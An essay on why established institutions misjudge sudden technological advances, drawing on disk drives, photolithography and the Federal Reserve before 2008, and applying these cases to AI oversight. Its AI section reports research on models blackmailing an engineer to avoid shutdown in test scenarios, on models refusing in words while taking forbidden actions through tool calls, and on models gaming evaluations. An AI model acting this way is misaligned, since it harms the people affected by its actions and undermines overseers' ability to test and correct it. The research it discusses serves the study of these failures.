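# Why Established Institutions Misjudge Sudden Advances in AI, and What Follows for Oversight

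## What counts as a discontinuity and as a misjudgement

Established organisations often misread new technology. Firms have dismissed inventions that later ruined them, and regulators have applied rules written for old machines to new ones. Historians, economists and sociologists have studied such failures for decades, in fields including disk drives, central banking and aviation. The subject has some urgency for artificial intelligence (AI), because the organisations that build, test and regulate it may have only months to notice that their understanding of it is out of date. An incumbent is any organisation, whether a manufacturer or a ministry, that already holds a place in a field when a new technology arrives.

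Deciding whether an incumbent has misjudged AI requires knowing how the technology changed and what the incumbent could reasonably have expected, both of which are harder to establish than they seem.

### Jumps above trend and changes of kind

People use the word "discontinuity" for two different events. In the first, a technology jumps above trend, improving far more than people would have predicted from its earlier progress. In the second, a technology changes in kind, so the categories and rules that people applied to its predecessor no longer fit.

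A jump ahead of trend and a change in kind can each happen without the other. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, estimates that the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper of 2009, was about 90 years ahead of the trend in building height. But it was not a new kind of building. Penicillin was a new kind of medicine, yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the trend for American deaths from syphilis. Nuclear weapons did both, putting the energy released per weight of explosive some 7,000 years ahead of trend and changing what a war between great powers could mean.

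A change of kind has no agreed measure. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI has broken with the past:

- whether simple models of scaling still predict performance
- whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
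- whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months

These are sensible things to watch, but Makrehchi attaches few numbers to them, and some concern society's response more than the technology itself. Two people could run all five and disagree about the result. (Makrehchi's own answer is that AI is continuous in its ordinary effects and possibly a rupture in its extreme ones.)

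For judging institutions, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether an assumption behind an existing rule now fails. A rule for programs that answer questions can be based on the assumption that a person reads the answer before anything happens. AI agents plan and act towards a goal using software tools, so that assumption may be false for them even if every test score has risen as predicted.

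### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts expresses a jump above trend as the number of years of progress that arrived at once. One extends the earlier trend to the date of the new result, subtracts the trend value from the observed value, and divides by what the trend adds in a year:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{observed value} - \text{trend value}}{\text{yearly increase of the trend}}$$

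Suppose the longest flight by an electric aircraft was 100 km in 2010 and 140 km in 2020. The trend adds 4 km a year and predicts 160 km for 2025. If an aircraft flies 280 km in 2025, it exceeds the trend by 120 km, which at 4 km a year is a jump of 30 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the same calculation in a different order. Applied here, the new record's gain of 140 km over the last one equals 35 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves 30. If the trend grows by a constant percentage, the calculation uses logarithms. A technology whose performance doubles every two years and suddenly reaches eight times its trend value is three doublings, or six years, ahead.

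AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years of progress moderate, and a bigger jump large. It requires at least two earlier data points, since otherwise there is no trend to depart from. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new point clearly departed from it. Catching up does not count, so if progress stalls for a century and then all the expected gains come at once, the jump is zero.

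Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve one fits to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, from the online forum LessWrong, relies on a similar point to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast. World economic output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern, so growth that would have astonished a medieval farmer can still fit the long-run trend.

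AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced a large, robust jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The AI cases in the collection were undramatic. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the modern boom in neural networks, showed no such jump either, but that comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition results.

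### A fast rise on one benchmark

On some tests, recent AI progress looks far more abrupt than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player is not told the controls or the goal and has to work them out by experiment. The score depends on how few actions this takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve all of the games in March 2026, while the leading AI models scored below 1%.

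By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also came from an adapted setup, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one, an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

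The setup matters because a model always runs inside other software during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this software, called a "harness", controls which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The adapted version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how those two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without any change to the model itself.

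So some of the headline rise came from the harness, but much of it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness about five weeks after OpenAI's July post.

One can roughly apply AI Impacts' measure of jumps above trend to OpenAI's models alone. From March to late July, the standard score rose at about 22 percentage points a year. At that rate, the further 55 points gained by early September represent around two and a half years of progress at once, well short of the ten-year cut-off. No score could have reached the cut-off, because the scale stops at 100% and even a perfect result would have been only about four years early. If one instead assumes exponential growth, which AI Impacts favours in ambiguous cases, the jump shrinks to two or three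 months. None of these figures deserves much trust, since the trend rests on only two data points. New benchmarks generally have this problem because designers aim them at whatever current models cannot do, so scores start near zero and there is little history to extrapolate.

The scores do not show a change in kind either. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but it declined to call the model a general intelligence and stressed that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The rise in scores is still strong evidence of fast improvement, and it surprised the people best placed to foresee it. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game, but on the adapted harness GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

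### The institutions that have to judge

The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, govern themselves largely through safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risk as its models improve. A framework often lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

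AI safety bodies outside the companies that build the models test them for dangerous abilities. They include public bodies like the UK AI Security Institute and independent ones like the American non-profit METR. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the Commerce Department does much of the work. It administers export controls and houses a centre that tests AI models.

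### Four errors

Imagine that one of these regulators is looking ahead in January to an AI agent that, by December, will be able to run a power company's computer network unattended. The regulator could go wrong by expecting too little: its experts predict that such an agent is five years away. This is an error about speed or size, and a written forecast will expose it. (Many recent forecasts of AI progress erred in this direction, whereas some famous early ones promised too much.)

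Misclassification is a separate failure, which better forecasting would not prevent. A regulator might correctly predict when an AI agent will arrive but treat it as ordinary office software, under rules that don't require anyone to monitor it while it runs. Rules that sort models by the computing power used to train them may lead to the same mistake.

The regulator can also see the change and fail to act. Its staff describe the agent accurately in a memo in June, but no one acts on it because the budget is spent or no official has the authority to intervene. Finally, the regulator can raise a false alarm. It bans such agents in November for fear of blackouts, when the evidence already showed they were harmless and useful.

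In practice, these errors occur together. An agency that mistakes AI agents for office software will probably also expect them to improve at the same pace. It still matters which error came first, because more research funding does little for an organisation that already knows what is coming but cannot act.

Outcomes alone do not prove any of these errors. An expert who gave an event a 10% chance was not necessarily wrong if it happened, and a precaution was not necessarily a false alarm if no disaster followed. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would fully prevent a $1 billion accident that has a 5% chance of occurring. The expected loss without it is $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying, even though 19 times out of 20 there would have been no accident without it. It stops being worth buying only if the chance is below 1%. Buying it was therefore a false alarm only if the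 institution had good reason at the time to put the chance below 1%. Likewise, an agency that ignored a warning made an error only if what it knew at the time justified acting.

### When an error is structural

An error is structural if it results from how an organisation is built, so that it would persist even if equally able people replaced the present staff. An analyst who misreads a graph has made an ordinary mistake, which a colleague may catch. If the analysts never see the graph because another department owns the data, the error is structural, because their replacements would not see it either.

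The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models and government experts mainly receive the test data that the companies choose to share. A more talented official in the same position would see the same selected data. If the selection led officials to a wrong conclusion, they would find the error hard to detect, though the arrangement does not show that this has happened.

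Nobody can rerun history with different staff, so any evidence that an institution's structure caused a misjudgement has to be indirect. That evidence is fairly good when the same mistake persists through several changes of leadership, or when it stops after a reorganisation that kept the same staff. A single failure proves little, because with hindsight one can find a structural explanation for almost any failure.

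### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Even a well-designed institution with able staff faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

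The United Nations panel, a group of scientists that the General Assembly established in 2025, restates the difficulty for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers want evidence before they commit themselves, but it may arrive only after the chance to act has gone. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, had used the same term with colleagues five months earlier, with more emphasis on the opposite risk that governments acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge attributed the difficulty of acting late to the technology becoming entrenched, whereas the panel attributes more of it to speed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it.

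Collingridge's dilemma assumes that waiting at least brings knowledge. This is less certain for AI, which also makes the dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The United Nations panel adds that many benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. It still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommends harder interactive tests, methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release. But it also reports that few organisations have paid for the interactive tests, and that outsiders can inspect the inner workings of a closed model only if its developer lets them.

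## How experience makes organisations mistake the new for the familiar

An organisation can misclassify a technology it understands better than almost anyone. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA prototyped a portable transistor radio. RCA was already skilled in transistors, radio circuits and speakers, but it saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, then a small and fairly new company, used the transistor radio to enter the American market. RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios, even though Sony made them under licence from RCA for many years.

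Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argue that the usual classification of innovations leaves out the kind that caught RCA off guard. That classification separates incremental innovations, which refine an existing design, from radical ones, which rest on different scientific and engineering principles. By that standard the portable radio was incremental, and incremental innovations are supposed to favour established firms.

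Their alternative is to ask separately what happens to a product's parts and what happens to the links between them. A room fan has a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing, and its architecture is the way these work together. An architectural innovation changes the links but leaves the ideas behind the parts much as they were. This gives four types of innovation:

| | Ideas behind the parts stay the same | Ideas behind the parts change |
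|---|---|---|
| Links stay the same | Incremental: a ceiling fan gets a better blade | Modular: a telephone gets a digital dial in place of an analogue one |
| Links change | Architectural: a portable fan replaces the ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning replaces the fan |

The boundaries are matters of degree. A portable fan, for instance, needs a smaller motor. A maker of ceiling fans already knows about motors, but it doesn't yet know how motor size, blade size and airflow affect each other in a small machine.

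### How a settled design shapes an organisation

When a technology is new, its makers experiment. Early cars ran on petrol, electricity or steam, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually most of the industry accepts one arrangement, which Henderson and Clark call a dominant design. After that, engineers no longer ask whether a car should run on petrol each time they design one. Firms compete by improving the parts, so they concentrate on learning about those parts and stop learning about other ways to combine them.

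A firm's knowledge of the links then becomes part of its routines. People talk most to the colleagues whose work affects their own, so a fan company might have a motor group and a blade group that report to the same supervisor and meet every week. These communication channels reflect how the motor and the blade affect each other, although nobody needs to say so. People also develop information filters, which are habits of ignoring what they don't need to know. The designers of the controls may find that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials. Engineers also form problem-solving habits. If a fan is too loud, they look first at how the motor and the housing interact, because that worked last time.

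These habits save a lot of time because nobody has to think about them, but for the same reason nobody checks whether they still apply. If the architecture changes, the motor and blade groups will keep meeting every week, but they may be discussing the wrong things and may not find out until the product fails.

In the 1970s, engineers at an American carmaker used their traditional methods to design a hood from a new high-strength steel, which allowed thinner and lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had worked well with the old steel, but nobody at the company really knew why, so nobody could have predicted that they would fail with the new one.

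Radical innovation is easier to recognise than a new arrangement of familiar parts. A fan company that faces central air conditioning can see that it knows nothing about compressors or refrigerants and has a lot to learn. If it faces a portable fan, it recognises every part and may conclude that it understands the whole. Surprisingly, then, less dramatic changes can confuse institutions more.

The claim is only about whether firms recognise a change. Henderson and Clark accept that radical innovation often causes established firms great trouble, because it makes their knowledge of both the parts and the links between them obsolete. A conspicuous new part can also distract people from a change in the links. Aircraft makers understood that the jet engine would require new expertise in engines, but failed to see how it would change the way the engine interacted with the rest of the plane.

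Even a firm that recognises an architectural innovation still has to work out which of its habits to drop, whereas a newcomer has no such habits and can organise itself around the new design from the start.

### Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA

Henderson and Clark explored the idea in the industry that makes photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuits on silicon wafers. An aligner positions a patterned mask over a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then uses light to transfer the pattern to the coating. The researchers collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than 100 people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and sent the resulting histories back to participants for correction.

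The core technology changed little in those years, but the industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Canon had 67% of the sales of one generation of machines and 21% of the next. Perkin-Elmer fell from 78% to 10%, and GCA from 55% to 12%, although the machines that displaced GCA's were still early in their commercial life when the data ended. These firms did not simply ignore what was coming. In nearly every case the incumbent invested heavily in the next generation and had little success with it. (This separates the theory from Clayton Christensen's better-known one, in which firms see a new technology and have business reasons to neglect it.)

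Kasper Instruments is the clearest example of an organisation mistaking the new for the familiar. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer during exposure. Contact produces a sharp image but can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap between them, but its image is slightly blurred.

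Contact and proximity aligners have nearly the same parts, but the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer does a different job in each. In a contact aligner, it only separates the two during alignment, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer during exposure. Its ability to do this depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine as well as on its own design.

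Kasper was the first company to offer a contact aligner with a proximity setting. It treated the project as a routine extension of its product line and slightly modified the old gap mechanism. Customers bought the machines but rarely used the new setting, and some complained that it was inaccurate. Kasper attributed many of their problems to processing error, meaning distortions that arise during the other steps of wafer manufacture. Processing error had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, and the company was sure that its gap mechanism was good enough, so it spent very little time improving the mechanism.

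Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated it using criteria the company had developed from its experience with contact aligners. The team missed the features that made Canon's machine better because it did not consider them important, and it called the machine "merely a copy" of Kasper's. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

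I would expect complaints from customers to correct a mistake like this.

 Kasper's customers gave it the right information, and it interpreted that information as more evidence for what it already believed.

GCA later made the same mistake about Nikon, whose machine it also called a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, its structure hindered its response, because its engineers worked in departments that each dealt with one component and few were responsible for understanding how the components interacted. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast the progress of the individual parts in two competing systems, but they failed to see how better lenses and coatings would combine to give the newer system a decisive advantage.

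Kasper and GCA had different staff and different rivals, so their identical mistake is fair but not conclusive evidence of a structural error. Kasper also had problems with its automatic alignment system and with high-volume manufacturing, and it changed its top management several times in the late 1970s. Henderson and Clark say other factors contributed at all three firms. They also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting incumbents, so the study cannot show how often incumbents cope with such innovation.

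Their claim that firms recognise radical innovations more easily has weaker support than their other claims and rests mainly on argument. When they wrote, the radical alternatives to optical aligners, which used X-rays or electron beams, were not yet in widespread production, so the aligner study contains no case of an incumbent facing a radical innovation in the market.

### The Federal Reserve before 2008

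Henderson and Clark suggested that their idea might extend to other work made up of linked tasks within a stable framework. Overseeing a financial system is such work, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept an unusually good record of a time it failed at it. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, meets eight times a year, and the Fed publishes the transcripts five years later.

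Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms bundled mortgages into securities and divided these into slices, some of which absorbed losses before others. They bundled the riskier slices again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Investors could also buy credit default swaps, which work like insurance against default. Loans, bonds and insurance were all familiar, but the links between them were new and meant that losses on risky "subprime" mortgages could threaten the whole financial system.

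Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) report findings in *What Were They Thinking?* that fit the idea of architectural innovation well, though they do not apply that label. They counted the words the committee used from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, whereas subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps rarely came up until 2007.

They also looked for signs that the Fed remembered Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after borrowing heavily to invest in complex derivatives. The Fed had arranged its rescue, and one governor had told the committee that the episode was important to study. From 1999 to 2006, the committee mentioned LTCM twice, both times in passing. Of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008, 12 mentioned it.

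The word counts rely on hindsight, since the researchers knew which words would turn out to matter. The committee's main job is to set interest rates, so it would have talked mostly about inflation and growth anyway. The neglect of LTCM is better evidence, because Fed officials had recognised the episode's importance at the time.

The committee did hear warnings. At a long discussion of housing in June 2005, one staff economist said that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20%, and Susan Bies, a Fed governor, pointed to the risky loans that private firms were turning into securities. Other staff were more optimistic, and one member called the information "comforting". In December 2006, Ben Bernanke, the chairman by then, said that most members saw a two-track economy, with the weak track making up about 15% of it. That was a sensible way to think about a slump in house building, but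 it left out the possibility that securities based on mortgages would cause banks and insurers to fail.

Golub and colleagues considered four explanations for the Fed's lack of concern. They found no evidence that financial firms had corrupted its officials, although public documents would be unlikely to contain such evidence. They think it more plausible that officials had come to share the industry's way of thinking.

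The researchers found partial support for the view that free-market ideology was to blame. Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, trusted banks' self-interest to limit their risks, but he also warned in 2005 that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses elsewhere. Committee members' views varied, but most believed the Fed should concentrate on inflation, rely on market discipline, and deal with a bubble after it burst. This approach had seemed to work after the dot-com crash of 2001, but that experience was a poor guide to 2008. The earlier crash, the researchers note in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, did not involve the borrowing and securitisation that made 2008 so dangerous.

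Economic models also explain part of the failure. In the Fed's main forecasting model, house prices mattered mostly through their effect on consumers' wealth. In September 2007, the Fed's research director told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models". But the members seldom mentioned academic theories and did not follow the models mechanically.

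Golub and colleagues give a large role to the fourth explanation, the Fed's routines. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, which made it hard for anyone to develop a colleague's concern. At one meeting in 2005, after Bies raised questions about the new mortgage securities, Greenspan suggested a coffee break. The members relied heavily on a staff briefing, the Greenbook, and about 60% of their comments on it expressed agreement. The summary and forecast in the January 2006 edition devoted 3 of their 51 pages to finance. When regional presidents relayed reports from local contacts, they cited manufacturers, shops and similar businesses about seven times as often as financial firms.

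Besides these information filters, the Fed had a gap in its communication channels. Its supervision division knew the most about risks at particular banks, but the division's staff took part in only four of the committee's meetings from 1996 to 2007. In March 2008, according to VoxEU, the president of the Boston Fed suggested that it might help to have some of them attend.

It might have helped, but one of those four meetings was the June 2005 housing discussion, which the supervisors attended, and the committee still came away reassured. The evidence shows that the Fed's routines could have muffled concern, but not that better routines would have changed the committee's conclusion.

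Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, offer an explanation that would also cover the June meeting. They argue that the committee used macroeconomics as its frame, a set of concepts that influences which facts people notice and how they explain them. This frame made it difficult to connect foreclosures, mortgage securities and the danger to the wider economy in a single account. Members also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively.

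An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, analysed transcripts from 2000 to 2008 using topic modelling, a statistical method that identifies groups of words that tend to occur together. The results suggested that the committee discussed each element of the crisis separately and never connected them. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, members showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious meltdown was under way.

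The two research teams disagree about how much economic theory shaped the committee's discussions. Golub and colleagues see mostly indirect influence, partly because members rarely mentioned theories. But people can rely on a theory without naming it, so this is weak evidence against Fligstein and colleagues. The topic models are not decisive either, because subjects might also stay separate if members speak in turn and seldom reply to each other. The answer matters for reform, because inviting supervisors to meetings would add a missing channel of communication but would achieve less if everyone present still treated housing and banking as separate subjects.

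Columbia University's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* describes how an influential group of macroeconomists predicted a crisis before 2008, based on imbalances in the global economy. The crisis they predicted never came, and their warnings drew attention away from the 2008 crisis.

### From chat systems to agents

Turning a chat system into an agent looks a lot like an architectural innovation. A developer can connect an existing language model to tools that send payments or change records. The model may be unchanged, but its output can now be a "tool call", an instruction that other software may carry out before anyone has read it. An institution with experience of chat systems would recognise all the parts, so the theory predicts that it would keep checking the models' text and give too little attention to their actions.

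The closest documented case comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did this. They considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. The vast majority of that training was ordinary chat without tool use. Like the method used by the carmaker's engineers, it had worked under earlier conditions, when people mostly used the models for chat, but it was not enough for agents.

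One of their experiments directly supports this explanation. When they added tool descriptions to the chat-based training without changing the users' requests, harmful behaviour in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for those requests.

The old training consisted of chat, but that was probably only part of the problem, and better chats might have prevented much of it. When the researchers trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, its harmful behaviour fell to almost nothing, although the chats involved no tools. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the tests reduced it only from 22% to 15%. The examples worked much better when the model also explained its ethical reasoning.

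Anthropic also did better than Kasper in an important respect, because it found the problem itself. Claude 4 was the first model family it assessed for such behaviour during training. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe how staff originally chose the training data or whether anyone objected, so an information filter is only one possible explanation. Anthropic later simulated a broader range of situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, and found worrying behaviour beyond the original blackmail tests.

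There is more direct evidence that chat tests can miss what agents do. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, and all of them sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. This still happened in 219 cases when the models had instructions that stressed safety.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how misleading a chat test could be. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat, a chat with tools available, and a version with tools that also put pressure on the model to comply. They then took the harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat and calculated how many led to an unsafe tool call in the matching version with tools:

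$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{all harmful requests refused in chat}}$$

Without the added pressure, the divergence ranged from 10% to 52% across five models. It was highest for Qwen3-14B, which refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. Someone who tested the model only in chat would have counted all of those as safe, but about 150 led to an unsafe action once the model had tools.

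The chat results were also a poor guide to which model was safer. Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat as Qwen3-14B, but its divergence was 23%, less than half of Qwen3-14B's. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, but this is not reassuring, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe.

All five are open models well behind the current frontier, so the figures may not hold for the models that matter most. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Safety reminders greatly reduced divergence in some models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but Qwen3-14B's fell only from 63% to 39%.

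Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its usual strength prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and it did so mostly by making the model stop using tools at all. The change from chat to action therefore seems to involve more than a single weakened safeguard.

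These experiments show that chat tests would mislead an institution that relied on them, but they don't show that any institution has been misled. Gupta and colleagues say that safety evaluation still concentrates on text, but they cite well-known training methods and benchmarks rather than a survey of what companies and AI safety bodies currently do. The United Nations panel's report that few organisations have paid for interactive tests also suggests a concentration on text, though a shortage of money could explain this just as well as a habit of thought.

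The evidence that AI institutions are repeating Kasper's mistake is therefore thin. It would be much stronger if researchers could read internal records like the Fed's transcripts, and incident reports would be a good place to start. For example, after an agent deletes a customer's files, the company might record the cause as a badly worded request because that explained most complaints about its chat system. If reviewers found many such reports where the real cause was how the model and its tools worked together, that would be equivalent to Kasper blaming processing error.

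## When institutions see the change but have reasons not to act

A second explanation for RCA's failure with the transistor radio is that the company understood the technology well enough, but its existing customers were worth more to it than the teenagers who bought Sony's pocket radios. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) notes that RCA did use transistors commercially, but in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes. Sony's teenage customers had not been buying radios at all.

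Better information may help an institution that doesn't see a change, but one that sees it and has reasons to hold back could have perfect information and still do nothing.

### Why good managers neglect an inferior product

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed this second explanation from the history of the fast-changing hard disk drive industry. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) describes his database of every drive that any company introduced from 1975 to 1994. The data contradicted his initial suspicion that leading firms failed because the technology moved too fast for them.

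Most new technologies gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, such as storage capacity. Christensen calls these technologies sustaining, and established firms led the development of every one of them, including the hardest. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of recording head. What defeated the leading firms were "disruptive" technologies, mainly smaller drives that engineers could build from off-the-shelf parts. In 1981, when the 5.25-inch drive had been on the market for less than a year, it looked like a poor substitute for the standard 8-inch drive:

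| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The 8-inch drive went into minicomputers, whose makers wanted capacity and speed and had little use for a smaller, lighter one. Desktop computer makers wanted one, but their market was only just emerging. A manager who moved engineers to the smaller drive would have taken them off a product that paying customers were asking for. But drives improved faster than customers' needs grew, so the small ones eventually became good enough for the older markets too.

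In a 1996 article, Christensen and Bower argue that projects without customers stall because money and momentum go to the projects that powerful customers want. This can happen without anyone deciding against the new technology, because middle managers choose which proposals to pass upwards, and those with large markets and identifiable buyers are easier to defend. According to Christensen and colleagues, this happened even when senior managers explicitly wanted to enter the new market. That would make the error structural, since new managers would face the same customers and profit margins.

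Christensen's figures also show that the industry was risky for established firms and new entrants alike. Of the 17 firms in it in 1976, 16 had failed or been sold by 1995. Another 129 firms entered during that period, and 109 of those failed too. Being established clearly didn't protect firms, but it is harder to show that it caused them to fail.

### What experts said about Christensen's own cases

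Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh reported the best-known test of the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and asked about 80 experts whether each case had four features the theory predicts. They didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), King adds that 58% of the experts were academics, and the others had written histories of the industries, analysed their finances or worked in them.

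| What the experts were asked about | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer but failed to | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The 9% is less damaging than it sounds, because it is largely due to the second row. The experts saw improvements outrunning needs in only 17 cases, so no more than 17 could have had all four features. But if the features were unrelated, one would expect four or five cases to have all of them by chance. Seven is not many more than that, so the features don't seem to occur together as a set.

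The economist Joshua Gans replied in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* that the second feature is a side issue, because a firm can give its customers exactly what they need and still lose to a technology they don't yet want. He would also discard the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving their products, since the theory is about well-run firms. And he would count only losses from which a firm never recovers, whereas King and Baatartogtokh counted any substantial loss of market share. One of them answered that the second feature is essential to Christensen's own explanation of how newcomers enter a market, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, which should have favoured the theory. Gans accepts that the cases as a whole don't fully support the theory.

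Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman also responded in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that more than 40 articles had already tested the theory, that it has more than four elements, and that the study used only 79 experts for 77 industries. The last objection seems the most serious, because with roughly one expert per industry, nobody can tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. King and Baatartogtokh argue correctly that a few random mistakes would hardly change the result, but the experts might share a bias towards explanations peculiar to their own industry.

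The most useful finding for judging institutions may be that in 30 of the cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded at all. American law schools could not move far into online teaching without losing their accreditation. Post offices had little control over wages or prices and lacked the skills to compete with email. An institution in this position might see the change and want to act, but be unable to.

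In other cases incumbents could have competed in the new technology but were probably right not to. The director of a research programme on corporate strategy said that "on average, managers make the right choices": firms with suitable skills tended to adopt the new technology, while weaker ones made what they could from a declining business. Kodak, which was not among the 77 cases, did compete. According to King, it became the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, but still went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm prospered by applying its chemical expertise to other products, such as coatings for flat screens.

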